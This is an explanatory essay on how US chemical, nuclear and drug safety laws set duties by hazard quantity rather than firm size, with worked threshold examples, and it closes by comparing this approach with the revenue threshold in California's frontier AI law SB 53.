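# Hazard-based and firm-size thresholds in chemical, nuclear and drug safety law, and what they imply for frontier AI

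## What can trigger a safety duty: the hazard, the activity or the size of the firm

In the United States, a company's duties under the safety laws for toxic chemicals, radioactive material, dangerous pathogens and new drugs depend mostly on what the company holds or does, and much less on its size. Where size matters, it usually affects fees and paperwork but not the safety standard.

Suppose a firm with 12 employees and a multinational each run a site that keeps 3,000 pounds of chlorine in a single process. A leak would send the same cloud of gas beyond the fence at either site, which is a reason to give both firms the same duties. The case for requiring less of the small firm is that it may have no process engineer to write a hazard analysis, has fewer sales to spread the cost over, and has fewer of its own workers near the tank.

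Under federal chemical law, large and small firms owe the same duties if they handle the same amount of a hazardous chemical. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, applies its Process Safety Management standard (PSM) to processes with 1,500 pounds of chlorine or more. The current text, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, contains no test of revenue or headcount. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel rule, the Risk Management Program (RMP), to protect people who live around such plants. It applies to "companies of all sizes", according to EPA's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions Overview*.

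OSHA considered lighter requirements for small businesses. While drafting PSM, it asked the public whether every covered industry needed to meet every provision. Most respondents opposed exempting small facilities, because the potential for a catastrophe depends on the amount of chemical present. OSHA agreed with them in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that announced the final rule.

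The White House's Office of Management and Budget had objected that the standard might cost small employers a lot, benefit them little, and so give large firms a competitive advantage. OSHA's own estimates support the concern about small employers' costs, but not the claim that they would benefit little. If companies could pass none of the cost on to customers, compliance would cut profits by an average of 3.2 percent at small establishments and 1.1 percent at large ones. But small firms would bear only about 10 percent of the total cost, while 21 percent of the deaths avoided would be in small establishments. These are forecasts by an agency defending its own rule, and OSHA assumed that PSM would prevent at least 80 percent of the injuries from such accidents.

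### Hazard triggers and firm-size triggers

A hazard trigger imposes duties based on the material a company holds or the activity it carries out, whichever company it is. The chlorine rule is triggered by quantity. Others are triggered by activity. OSHA applies PSM to the manufacture of explosives in any quantity, and anyone who wants to sell a new drug must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. A firm-size trigger imposes or lifts duties based on revenue, headcount or another measure of the company.

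In 1995 EPA proposed to sort plants partly by headcount. In certain industries, sites with 100 or more full-time employees would have had to adopt the full accident prevention program within three years, and in some of those industries sites with 20 to 99 employees would have had eight years. One might defend such a test as a rough proxy for hazard, since big operations may hold more chemicals and do more damage. Commenters objected that headcount does not reliably track risk or the quantity on site, and that the test could reward firms for cutting staff. Some added that smaller sites may pose a greater risk because they may have fewer resources to manage hazards.

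EPA gave up the idea of a headcount threshold in its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996). It noted that a highly automated process can be more complex than a labor-intensive one yet need fewer people, and that an agency concerned about chemical quantity can measure it directly. Accident reports appeared to show that larger sites had more releases and larger ones, but EPA suspected that this partly reflected which sites chose to report. EPA therefore never established that small sites are as dangerous as large ones. Its case against headcount was mainly that a better measure was available, and that case is weaker where the hazard is hard to measure.

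The choice of trigger also affects what a firm will do to avoid the duty. In the guidance attached to PSM, OSHA suggests that smaller businesses order smaller shipments and keep their inventory below the threshold, or spread their storage around the site so that a leak in one place does not cause a leak in another (eCFR). Holding less chlorine to avoid the duty reduces the worst accident a firm can have, whereas staying under a headcount limit can leave the same amount of chlorine on site. Smaller shipments do add some risk, since more deliveries mean more truck journeys and more hoses to connect.

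### Four ways to ease the load on a small firm

Lawmakers and agencies that want to spare small firms can exempt them from a duty, inspect them less, charge them less, or help them comply. All four are relief for small businesses, but they affect the people who live near the hazard very differently.

An exemption removes the duty itself. In a minor example from the Clean Air Act material on govinfo, Congress in 1999 required companies covered by RMP to hold a public meeting about what their accident plans meant for the neighborhood, but let small businesses post a summary instead. Their duty to prevent accidents did not change. A broader exemption could have removed the prevention measures too.

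Lighter inspection leaves the safety duty in place but makes a breach less likely to be caught. For decades, Congress has used OSHA's budget to bar routine safety inspections of employers with ten or fewer workers in industries with low injury rates.

Reduced fees for small firms change only what those firms pay. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and most civilian uses of radioactive material, must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. According to NRC's *License Fees*, a licensee that meets the agency's definition of a small entity can certify this on a form and pay a reduced annual fee. The practice dates from the fiscal 1991 fee rule, when the agency concluded that annual fees would significantly burden a substantial number of small licensees (NRC, 2022). The stated aim, according to NRC's *Fiscal Year 2025 U.S. Nuclear Regulatory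 Commission Small Entity Compliance Guide*, is to let small entities compete in the nuclear industry. That reason is economic and implies nothing about whether small licensees are safer.

Regulators can make a standard cheaper to meet without weakening it by helping firms comply. OSHA wrote two nonmandatory appendices to PSM with small businesses in mind. EPA supplied a model plan for ammonia refrigeration and reference tables that let a firm without a modeling expert estimate how far a toxic cloud would travel.

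A precedent for one of these measures therefore doesn't justify another. For instance, the NRC's reduced fees don't justify excusing a small company from a safety test.

### Threshold quantities, tiering and the sum of fractions

A threshold quantity is the amount of a listed substance that triggers a set of duties. OSHA's duties begin at that amount and EPA's just above it. In the Clean Air Act, Congress told EPA to set each threshold according to properties such as toxicity, volatility and flammability, and according to the amount that could be expected to cause death or serious harm if it escaped. That instruction doesn't mention the owner's size. Later in the same section, Congress required EPA's accident prevention rules to "recognize differences in size" as appropriate and told the agency to consider the concerns of small business. EPA interpreted these passages to mean that size could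 not affect which chemicals it listed or where it set the thresholds, but could affect how much a covered site had to do.

OSHA derived its thresholds from estimates of physical harm. For explosive chemicals, it calculated how much material would produce a blast wave of 2.3 pounds per square inch at a distance of 100 meters. For toxic chemicals, it used a standard model of how gas spreads downwind, assuming a steady leak at ground level for one hour, a wind of 4.3 meters per second, and nothing on site to stop the cloud. It then rounded the results, which gave thresholds of 100 pounds for phosgene, 250 for methyl isocyanate, 1,500 for chlorine and 10,000 for anhydrous ammonia.

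Setting such thresholds takes a fair amount of judgment. Between the proposal and the final rule, OSHA doubled the threshold for ammonia. It also cut the threshold for the chemical 3-bromopropyne from 7,500 pounds to 100, because it decided that the chemical's toxicity mattered more than its tendency to react.

Under a single threshold, a small increase in quantity can trigger every duty at once. PSM does not cover a process with 1,499 pounds of chlorine but applies in full at 1,500 pounds. Tiered rules instead add duties in steps above the first threshold. EPA sorts processes into three programs and reserves the lightest for those whose worst-case release would not reach the public and which have had no accident with off-site consequences in the past five years. The NRC tiers its security rules for radioactive sources by activity, the rate at which the material decays. In NRC's *Appendix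 A to Part 37*, cesium-137 enters Category 2 at 1 terabecquerel (TBq) and the stricter Category 1 at 100 TBq.

Thresholds for single substances leave a gap, because a site could hold a little less than the limit of several dangerous things at once. The NRC closes it with the sum of fractions. The company divides the amount it holds of each substance by that substance's threshold and adds up the results. The duties apply if

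Σ(qᵢ/Qᵢ) ≥ 1

where qᵢ is the amount held of substance i and Qᵢ is its threshold. FindLaw's *10 CFR Pt. 37, App. A* reproduces the federal instructions for the fractions, and Ohio's version, NRC's *Appendix A to Rule 3701:1-37-01*, has the same test with its cut-off at 1.0.

Suppose a company keeps 0.6 TBq of cesium-137 and 0.4 TBq of iridium-192 at one location. The Category 2 thresholds are 1 TBq and 0.8 TBq, so each source is below its threshold. But the two fractions of the thresholds add up to 0.6/1 + 0.4/0.8 = 1.1, which is more than 1, so the Category 2 duties apply. The same sum for the Category 1 thresholds of 100 TBq and 80 TBq is only 0.011, so the Category 1 duties do not.

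For its listed toxic and reactive chemicals, OSHA compares each quantity only with that chemical's own limit. A process with 1,400 pounds of chlorine and 200 pounds of methyl isocyanate is under both limits, so PSM does not cover it, though adding the two quantities as fractions of their limits, as the NRC does, would give 1.73.

### Who counts as small

A small entity is a business, non-profit or local government below a size standard set by the Small Business Administration (SBA) or another agency. The Small Business Act of 1953 authorized the SBA to set these standards so that only small businesses would receive its assistance. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Size Standards* counts 1,037 industrial classifications with their own standards. Most standards limit the number of employees or annual receipts. In the SBA's *Small Business Size Standards by NAICS Industry*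 (2020), each limit applies to a firm and its affiliates combined, which keeps a large company from qualifying by splitting itself into small ones.

Other agencies adapt these standards to the organizations they regulate. The NRC counts a service company as small if its receipts averaged $8.0 million a year or less over its last five fiscal years, and a manufacturer as small if it averaged 500 or fewer employees over the past year. Non-profits with receipts of up to $8.0 million and towns with fewer than 50,000 people also qualify. A subsidiary of a large entity does not qualify, however few people it employs.

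"Small" in this legal sense therefore includes firms much larger than the 12-person chlorine firm, since a manufacturer with 480 employees passes the NRC's test. It also describes the whole organization, whereas the headcount test that EPA abandoned counted workers at the plant. If a multinational runs a plant with a dozen workers, the plant is a small facility, but no agency would call its owner a small firm. So a study that finds more accidents at small plants may not be evidence about small firms.

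### Where these laws came from

Congress passed these laws one at a time, often after a disaster. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened civilian nuclear power to private companies and required them to hold federal licenses. Drug makers already had to prove that their drugs were safe, and the drug amendments of 1962, passed after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, required them to prove that the drugs worked as well.

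For chemicals, the turning point was the disaster in Bhopal, India, in December 1984, when methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant owned by a subsidiary of Union Carbide. OSHA put the deaths at more than 2,000, and later estimates are much higher. National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) reviews several investigations that traced the disaster to human and management failures as well as technical ones. Eight months later, a release at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people. Union Carbide was one of the largest chemical companies in the world, so neither accident could be attributed to a small firm's lack of resources.

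Congress ordered both chemical rules in the Clean Air Act Amendments of November 1990. It gave OSHA one year to issue a process safety standard with 14 required elements, and told EPA to list at least 100 substances with thresholds and to require risk management plans from sites that exceeded them. OSHA had already proposed its standard that July, and it finished PSM in February 1992. EPA finished RMP in June 1996.

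Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, raises the same question. A model's danger can't be measured in pounds, and some lawmakers have fallen back on the size of the firm. California's 2025 law, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company with little revenue and a dangerous model would be in roughly the same position as the 12-person chlorine firm, but it would not owe the same duties as its larger competitor.

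## Chemical plants: how OSHA and EPA count pounds and scale duties

OSHA's and EPA's rules both start with how much of a dangerous chemical a plant holds in one process. Neither adds up what a company owns across all its sites, so a corporation with fifty warehouses may fall outside both rules while a family firm with one warehouse falls under both. Coverage depends on what counts as one process, which chemicals each agency lists, and where each agency set its thresholds.

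### What OSHA counts as one process

The PSM standard, as published in the eCFR, defines a process as any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical, including using, storing, making or handling it, or moving it around the site. Tanks joined by pipes count as a single process, as do separate tanks close enough together for one accident to release the chemical from both.

Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *AKOSH Program Directive No. 24-04* (2024) reproduces OSHA's instructions to its inspectors, including the case of a warehouse full of shaving cream and hair spray. Each can holds at most 33 ounces of product, and only part of that is flammable propellant gas. But a fire in one can could spread to the cans beside it, so OSHA adds up the propellant in all of them. If each can held half a pound of propellant, 20,000 cans would reach the 10,000-pound threshold for flammable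 gas, and the warehouse would have to meet every PSM requirement even if it complied with the fire code.

OSHA counts the amount of a chemical present at any one moment. A water treatment company could use 50,000 pounds of chlorine in a year and stay outside PSM, provided it never had 1,500 pounds in the process at once. The company would have to be able to prove this to an inspector. The likelihood of a release doesn't matter, so an operator can't escape the rule by arguing that its tanks are unusually safe.

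For most listed chemicals, the employer counts the chemical in any mixture where it makes up at least 1 percent, and counts only the chemical's own weight. In OSHA's example, a 2,000-pound mixture that is half chloropicrin, a toxic fumigant, contains 1,000 pounds of the chemical, twice the 500-pound threshold. The employer can leave out any part of the process where the chemical's vapor pressure is below a limit set by OSHA, because little of it would evaporate into the air.

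### Thresholds for toxic and flammable chemicals

According to OSHA's *Process Safety Management* (2000), Appendix A to PSM lists more than 130 toxic and reactive chemicals. Their thresholds range from 100 to 15,000 pounds. Acrolein, a liquid whose vapor badly irritates the lungs, has a threshold of 150 pounds, compared with 1,500 pounds for chlorine.

A flammable chemical doesn't need to be on the list for PSM to apply. The rule covers 10,000 pounds or more of any gas in OSHA's most flammable category, or of any liquid with a flash point below 100°F. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapor to ignite. Inspectors total the flammable gases and flammable liquids in a process separately. A process with 9,000 pounds of each is therefore outside the rule, although all 18,000 pounds could burn in the same fire.

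Two exceptions take a good deal of flammable material out of PSM. The first covers hydrocarbon fuel that a site burns only for its own use, so a pottery can keep more than 10,000 pounds of propane for its kilns without PSM applying. The second covers flammable liquids in tanks at roughly atmospheric pressure, as long as the liquid stays below its boiling point without refrigeration. PSM also leaves out retail facilities, discussed later, and farms that store ammonia as fertilizer. All of these exceptions depend on what the operator does with the chemical or how it stores it, so a large pottery gets the fuel exception on the same terms as a small one.

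PSM applies to distilleries, but OSHA does not currently enforce it there unless a worker dies or a catastrophe occurs in a process that uses alcohol (Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development).

### What PSM requires once it applies

An employer must first compile written information about the chemicals, the process and the equipment. A team then carries out a process hazard analysis, a structured study of what could go wrong and what would stop it. The team must include someone with engineering expertise, someone who knows the method of analysis, and at least one employee who knows the process being studied. The team must revisit the analysis at least every five years.

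Most of the other duties are meant to ensure that the analysis matches what happens in the plant. The employer must write operating procedures and certify each year that they are current, train operators and retrain them at least every three years, inspect and test equipment, and check its contractors' safety records. Before changing a chemical or equipment, it must work out how the change would affect safety. It must also have a permit system for welding near the process and an emergency plan for the whole site. If an accident causes a catastrophic release, or could reasonably have caused one, the employer must begin an investigation within 48 hours. It must also audit its compliance every three years.

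A small firm takes on all of these duties as soon as it reaches a threshold, but the amount of work depends on the process, not the firm's size. The hazard analysis has to be "appropriate to the complexity of the process" (eCFR). According to OSHA's guidance, a team can be as small as two people, and a simple checklist may be enough for a standard piece of equipment. A small firm with a complicated reactor therefore has to do a more thorough analysis than a multinational with one simple tank.

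Employers don't register with OSHA when they pass a threshold, so the agency has no list of its own showing which sites PSM covers. A small plant whose owner has never heard of the rule could go unnoticed for years.

### EPA's list and its thresholds

EPA does have such a list, because RMP requires each covered site to file a plan with the agency. According to EPA's *Fact Sheet*, the program covers about 11,500 sites, including refineries, water treatment works, farm suppliers and food manufacturers. It covers a site if one of its processes contains more than the threshold quantity of any of the 77 toxic or 63 flammable substances that EPA lists.

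EPA set the toxic thresholds in 1994 by ranking each substance on how little of it is dangerous to breathe and how readily it gets into the air. A very toxic gas therefore has a lower threshold than a less toxic liquid that evaporates slowly. The toxic thresholds range in steps from 500 to 20,000 pounds. Every listed flammable substance has a threshold of 10,000 pounds, which EPA based on the danger of a vapor cloud explosion.

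OSHA and EPA were both trying to prevent the same kind of release, yet some of their numbers are far apart:

| Chemical | PSM threshold (pounds) | RMP threshold (pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Acrolein | 150 | 5,000 |
| Methyl isocyanate | 250 | 10,000 |
| Chlorine | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Methyl isocyanate, the chemical that escaped at Bhopal, has an EPA threshold 40 times OSHA's. This is probably partly because it is a liquid at room temperature, like acrolein, and EPA ranked it as less hazardous than if it were a gas because it would enter the air more slowly. EPA is also concerned with people outside the plant, while OSHA is concerned with workers who may be standing next to the tank. Even so, a factor of 40 suggests that a threshold reflects an agency's assumptions as well as the chemical. A plant with 5,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate would have to meet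 OSHA's PSM requirements but would not have to file a plan with EPA unless another chemical required it.

### The worst-case release and the three programs

Every site under RMP must estimate how far its worst release would travel. For a toxic gas such as ammonia, the operator assumes that the largest single vessel or pipe empties in ten minutes:

release rate = pounds in the largest vessel / 10 minutes

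It then assumes a light wind of 1.5 meters per second and very stable air, which keep a cloud concentrated over a long distance. The operator can count passive protection such as a dike or an enclosure, but not alarms, shut-off valves or anything else that has to activate during the release. The operator then uses a model or one of EPA's look-up tables to find the distance at which the gas thins to a set concentration, which for ammonia is about 200 parts per million. For flammable substances, the operator calculates the distance at which the pressure wave from an explosion would fall to 1 pound per square inch.

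The distance helps decide which of three programs applies to the process. A process qualifies for Program 1, the lightest, if its worst-case distance doesn't reach any homes, schools or other public places, it has had no accident with off-site consequences in the past five years, and the facility has coordinated emergency procedures with local responders.

A process that fails the test for Program 1 goes into Program 3 if OSHA's PSM applies to it or if it belongs to one of several industries that EPA names, such as oil refining and pulp milling. Otherwise it goes into Program 2. The prevention duties in Program 3 are essentially those of PSM, so a plant that complies with OSHA's rule already meets most of them. Program 2 has simpler duties and omits, for example, the formal review of changes and the permits for welding.

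None of these tests involves revenue or headcount. EPA designed Program 2 to cover "in many cases, simpler processes at smaller businesses" (EPA), but eligibility depends on the process, so a multinational can use Program 2 for a simple process while a small refinery can't use it.

A plant's duties can depend on its neighbors, because the worst-case distance is measured outward from the plant. If a developer builds houses within that distance of a remote plant, a process that qualified for Program 1 no longer does, because a worst-case release could now reach people. This happens even if nothing in the plant has changed.

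### A small cold store and a large company

Suppose a family firm with 15 employees runs a cold store for fruit. Its refrigeration system contains 11,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia (ammonia without water), with 8,000 pounds in the largest tank and the rest in pipes, compressors and cooling coils. No single vessel holds 10,000 pounds, but the parts are connected and so count as one process. PSM and RMP both apply because the total is above both agencies' thresholds.

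For the worst case, the firm assumes that the 8,000-pound tank empties in ten minutes, a rate of 800 pounds a minute. If the cold store is in a town, the cloud would almost certainly reach a house or a business, so the process doesn't qualify for Program 1. Because PSM applies, the process is in Program 3, the same program as a refinery, rather than Program 2.

A food company with 20,000 employees might have a warehouse whose refrigeration system contains 9,000 pounds of ammonia. Neither PSM nor RMP would apply to that warehouse. The company would still have general duties to control serious hazards, which the next section covers, but it wouldn't have to write a process hazard analysis or file a risk management plan. If it had twenty such warehouses, with 180,000 pounds of ammonia between them, neither rule would apply to any of them.

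| | Family firm's cold store | Large company's warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the company | 15 | 20,000 |
| Ammonia in the process | 11,000 pounds | 9,000 pounds |
| PSM | Applies | Does not apply |
| RMP | Program 3, unless it qualifies for Program 1 | Does not apply |

Counting each site separately gives the company with the safety department fewer duties, but this is defensible because the danger to people nearby depends on the ammonia next to them. The twenty warehouses are in different places, and an accident at one releases at most 9,000 pounds. It is harder to defend treating the warehouse and the cold store so differently when the cold store has only 22 percent more ammonia. If the cold store stands among orchards and the warehouse stands beside a school, the warehouse is probably more dangerous. RMP takes the school into account only after a site has passed the threshold.

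### How Europe does it

The European Union's main law on chemical accidents is the Seveso III directive of 2012, named after the Italian town where a factory released dioxin in 1976. It sorts sites into two tiers by how much of a dangerous substance they hold. A lower-tier site must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier site must also write a detailed safety report and an internal emergency plan. The lower tier begins at 50 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia and 10 for chlorine, and the upper tier at 200 and 25.

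Seveso III counts everything an operator has at one establishment, and it adds different substances together with a sum of fractions. Suppose a site has 30 tonnes of ammonia and 5 tonnes of chlorine. Each is below its lower-tier threshold, but

30/50 + 5/10 = 1.1

which is more than 1, so the lower-tier duties apply. The same sum with the upper-tier thresholds is 30/200 + 5/25 = 0.35, so the upper-tier duties don't. The operator does separate sums for health hazards, for fire and explosion, and for harm to the environment. This closes the gap that PSM leaves for sites with several toxic chemicals. Seveso III also has thresholds for whole classes of substances, such as those that are acutely toxic to breathe, so a newly invented toxic chemical can count before anyone adds its name to a list.

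The European thresholds are often much higher, though. The family firm's 11,000 pounds of ammonia is about 5 tonnes, a tenth of the lower-tier threshold. But the European threshold for methyl isocyanate is 0.15 tonnes, or about 330 pounds, which is close to OSHA's and far below EPA's. Neither tier depends on company size. For a drafter, Seveso III is mainly useful as a model for softening a threshold, by starting with light duties and adding heavier ones as the quantity grows.

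### Dangerous chemicals that are not on the lists

A safety rule that applies only to listed chemicals does not protect people from unlisted ones. In May 2026 a tank of methyl methacrylate, a liquid used to make Plexiglass, began to overheat at a GKN Aerospace plant in Garden Grove, California, and about 50,000 people had to leave their homes. Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Faces Scrutiny After GKN Thermal Runaway Incident* (2026) explains that when the liquid gets warm, its molecules begin to join into a solid, which releases heat that speeds up the reaction. AP's *California chemical tank threat not over yet for 16,000 people* attributes the overheating to a failed valve in the cooling system, and reports that a crack formed by chance and relieved the pressure, which helped avert a catastrophic explosion.

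Neither Appendix A nor EPA's list includes methyl methacrylate. The tank held up to 7,000 gallons, or roughly 55,000 pounds, more than five times PSM's threshold for flammable liquids. Whether the federal rule applied would still depend on the exception for atmospheric tanks. Methyl methacrylate boils at about 213°F, so it needs no refrigeration to stay below its boiling point. GKN was cooling it to stop it from reacting. If the tank was built for roughly atmospheric pressure, the exception would seem to apply, even though its logic is unrelated to the danger that caused the evacuation. If the tank was a pressure vessel, as Chemical Processing's description suggests, the exception would not apply.

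In October 2026 a tank of glycidyl methacrylate, a related chemical, exploded in Toledo, Ohio, and forced more evacuations, according to PBS News' *Chemical tank explosion in Ohio of glycidyl methacrylate forces evacuations* (2026). The chemical isn't on either list, and its flash point of about 170°F is too high for PSM's rule on flammable liquids. A tank of it would therefore not trigger PSM or RMP by itself, whatever the size of the tank or the company that owns it.

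These cases fit a pattern that regulators have long known about. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed 167 serious accidents from 1980 to 2001 that involved uncontrolled reactions. It concluded in 2002 that more than half involved chemicals that neither rule covered.

The agencies could add chemicals one at a time, but that would solve only part of the problem, because whether a chemical reacts dangerously depends on its temperature, on contamination and on what it touches. Two harmless tanks can become dangerous if someone connects the wrong hose. A hazard trigger could instead cover any process in which a runaway reaction is possible, but the employer would then have to study the process to learn whether the rule applied, and a small firm without a chemist might get it wrong. Seveso III's classes don't fully solve the problem either.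 The Garden Grove tank held about 25 tonnes, far below the ordinary lower-tier threshold of 5,000 tonnes for a flammable liquid of that kind.

### The cliff at the threshold, and how firms stay under it

Because all of PSM's duties begin at the threshold, an owner has a strong reason to keep quantities just below it. RMP's three programs weaken that incentive only a little, since a site that reaches the ammonia threshold normally falls under PSM and goes straight to Program 3 if there are people nearby. Tiers by quantity, as in Seveso III, would increase duties more gradually. But a single threshold is easy to check, and a small firm can tell whether it is covered by reading a delivery note.

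Some ways of staying under the threshold reduce the danger. If the cold store replaced part of its system with a design that needed only 6,000 pounds of ammonia, the worst possible leak would be much smaller, without shifting the risk to anyone else. Dilution can also help, because PSM covers solutions of ammonia in water only when they are more than 44 percent ammonia, and a weak solution gives off far less gas than the pure chemical.

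Splitting the stock is more doubtful. Suppose the cold store divided its 11,000 pounds between two independent systems of 5,500 pounds, far enough apart that an accident at one could not involve the other. If any system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing all its ammonia, then

one system: 1/1,000 × 11,000 = 11 pounds a year on average

two systems: 2 × 1/1,000 × 5,500 = 11 pounds a year on average

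The average loss is the same and an accident of some kind is about twice as likely, but the largest cloud is half the size. This is probably better for the neighbors, because a smaller cloud may never reach them, though it may not help the workers, who are close to any leak. Even so, PSM and RMP would no longer cover the firm.

Splitting stock between sites can move the risk onto people who had none before. If the firm sent half its ammonia to a second warehouse in a denser part of town, both warehouses would be under the threshold, and more people might be within reach of a leak. The extra truck journeys for smaller shipments also fall outside both rules. A firm could also switch to a hazardous chemical that is on neither list, and in EPA's records this would look the same as a switch to a harmless one.

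No one seems to know how often firms do each of these things. EPA's count of registered sites fell by 886, from 12,396 in 2014 to 11,510 in 2023. Firms may have closed some of those sites, made some safer, and moved the stock from others elsewhere. EPA has proposed adding voluntary questions about safer technology to the form that a site submits when it leaves the program.

### The rewrites of 2017, 2019, 2024 and 2026

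PSM has hardly changed since 1992, but EPA has revised RMP repeatedly since a fertilizer depot in West, Texas, exploded in 2013 and killed 15 people. Mondaq's *From West, Texas, To Washington, DC* (2026) counts the current rewrite as the fourth since the explosion, with Democratic administrations adding requirements and Republican ones removing them.

The 2017 rule required paper mills, refineries and chemical manufacturers to study whether they could use safer technology. It also required some sites to hire outside auditors and look for the root causes of accidents. Most of the rule never took effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), and in 2019 the agency removed most of the new prevention duties.

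In 2024 EPA brought many of them back and went further on safer technology. All refineries and chemical manufacturers with Program 3 processes would have to study safer alternatives. Three groups would also have to adopt at least one practicable measure, such as a blast wall or a less dangerous chemical: sites within a mile of another such site, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in one particular process, and sites that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis. The compliance date for many of these duties is May 10, 2027.

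In February 2026 EPA proposed to undo much of this before it took effect. Existing plants would no longer have to study or adopt safer technology, but the operator of a new Program 3 process in any industry would have to do the study. EPA proposed either dropping the requirement for outside audits or keeping it for ten years for sites with two accidents within five years. The public could search EPA's records for hazardous sites by county, but not on a map. EPA estimates that the changes would save about $235 million to $240 million a year, including $169 million from no longer requiring plants to adopt safer technology.

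EPA's main evidence is that accidents have been falling. Registered sites had 147 in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a drop of 45 percent. The number of sites also fell, but that explains little of it:

2014: 147/12,396 = 11.9 accidents per 1,000 sites

2023: 81/11,510 = 7.0 accidents per 1,000 sites

The rate fell by about 41 percent. Most of the 2017 duties never took effect, so the improvement happened largely without them. This supports EPA's claim that many plants already had good prevention programs, but it doesn't show that further duties would be useless. Counting accidents also gives a small leak the same weight as a disaster, and the program exists to prevent disasters.

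EPA also argues that recent data have not shown that the 2024 requirements reduce accidents. This evidence is weak because many of those requirements are not due until 2027 and could hardly have affected the data. The evidence from the states is also weak. In 2019 EPA compared New Jersey, which already required studies of safer technology, with the rest of the country and found that its accident rate was no lower. In 2022 EPA concluded that the comparison was inconclusive because the relevant industries in New Jersey had at most two accidents a year. With so few accidents, even a halving of the rate might go undetected for many years.

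So the disagreement is largely about what to do without good data. In 2024 EPA's view was that plants with dangerous chemicals should look for safer methods before an accident forces them to. In 2026 it would rather not impose large costs on whole industries without evidence of a benefit, and would instead use enforcement against individual plants whose prevention programs it finds inadequate. The second approach is cheaper, but it depends on EPA finding those plants before they have an accident.

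Critics of the proposal point to how many people live near these plants. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* says over 175 million Americans, including one in three schoolchildren, live under the threat of a chemical disaster. That figure doesn't measure how likely a disaster is. Dominique Brown's LA School Report commentary, *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk*, claims that fires, leaks and explosions happen at American industrial sites every other day. That would be about 180 a year, more than twice EPA's 81 for 2023. Both figures could be right, since EPA counts only accidents that sites must report under RMP. A fire involving a chemical that isn't on EPA's list would not appear in its total, and adding duties for listed chemicals would not necessarily have prevented it.

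The comment period closed on April 10, 2026, and EPA does not seem to have issued a final rule by October. The 2024 rule therefore remains in force, and plants must decide whether to spend money preparing for duties that EPA may remove before the May 2027 deadline.

The administrations disagreed about how much to require, but none proposed to set the duties by company size. EPA has said that it considered facility size in 2024 when deciding where to focus, as the Clean Air Act permits, but the tests it adopted were a plant's industry, its distance from other plants, its process and its accident record. The 2026 proposal would add whether the process is new, and might change how many accidents trigger an audit. EPA expects small entities to save money under the proposal, but the savings would come from reducing everyone's duties.

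## General duty clauses: safety obligations below the thresholds

A company that stays below every threshold quantity, or uses a dangerous chemical that is on neither OSHA's nor EPA's list, still has some safety duties. Two federal laws each contain a general duty clause, a broad duty to control serious hazards that applies even where no specific rule does. OSHA enforces one to protect workers, and EPA enforces the other to protect anyone a chemical release could hurt. Neither clause has a minimum quantity or firm size.

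### OSHA's clause

Section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, reproduced in US Code's *Duties of employers and employees* (2022), requires every employer to keep its workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring its workers, or are likely to. The Act's definition of an employer, quoted in OSHRC's *Martin Iron Works, Inc*, covers any private business that affects commerce and has employees. The duty therefore applies to a firm with one employee but not to a self-employed person with none.

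The duty covers only the employer's employees, as National Law Review notes, so a company doesn't breach it by endangering people who live nearby.

The hazard can be of any kind. According to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, OSHA has cited employers under the clause for having no alarms to warn of chemical leaks, failing to train workers, and putting valves where workers couldn't reach them safely. An employer that complies with a specific OSHA standard may still breach the clause if it knows the standard is inadequate. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this reading of the clause in 1987, in a case between the United Auto Workers and General Dynamics.

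### What OSHA has to prove

The leading case began with an accident on a construction site. According to Quimbee's *National Realty and Construction Co. v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, a foreman named O. C. Smith was riding on the running board of a front-end loader when its engine stalled on a dirt ramp. He jumped off, and the loader toppled onto him and killed him. From the appeals court's 1973 decision, later cases drew four things that OSHA must prove:

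1. A condition or activity in the workplace presented a hazard to employees.
2. The employer or its industry recognized the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm.
4. The employer had a feasible way to eliminate the hazard or substantially reduce it.

OSHA lost the case on the fourth point. National Realty already had a policy against riding on equipment, and OSHA had not shown what further steps the company should have taken or that they would have worked. Without that evidence, the death on the site was not enough to prove a breach.

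The second element matters most to small firms, because OSHA can meet it by showing that the industry knows about the hazard. An owner who didn't know about a danger can't use that as a defense if other firms in the trade understand it. A hazard can also count as recognized even if people can't detect it with their own senses. An appeals court held this in 1974 in the American Smelting case, which Justia reproduces, rejecting the company's argument to the contrary. OSHA had tested the air at a plant in Omaha after a complaint and cited the company for airborne lead.

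Courts generally judge the third element by how severe the injuries would probably be if an accident happened, not by how likely the accident is. A rare but deadly explosion can therefore meet it.

### EPA's clause

Congress added the second clause in November 1990, as section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act. It binds the owners and operators of any fixed site that produces, processes, handles or stores a chemical on EPA's RMP list "or any other extremely hazardous substance", according to EPA's *The General Duty Clause* (2020). They must identify the hazards of a release using appropriate methods, design and maintain a safe facility, and minimize the consequences of any release that occurs.

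Congress did not define "extremely hazardous substance", and EPA has no complete list of them. SAFTENG's *For CAA section 112(r)(1), General Duty, what are the chemicals* instead cites criteria in a Senate report. Under these criteria, a substance qualifies if a brief exposure after a release could cause death, injury or property damage because the substance is, for example, toxic, flammable or reactive. EPA reads the term broadly, according to its *Chemical Accident Prevention Enforcement*. The methyl methacrylate in the Garden Grove tank would very probably qualify, though it is on neither agency's list.

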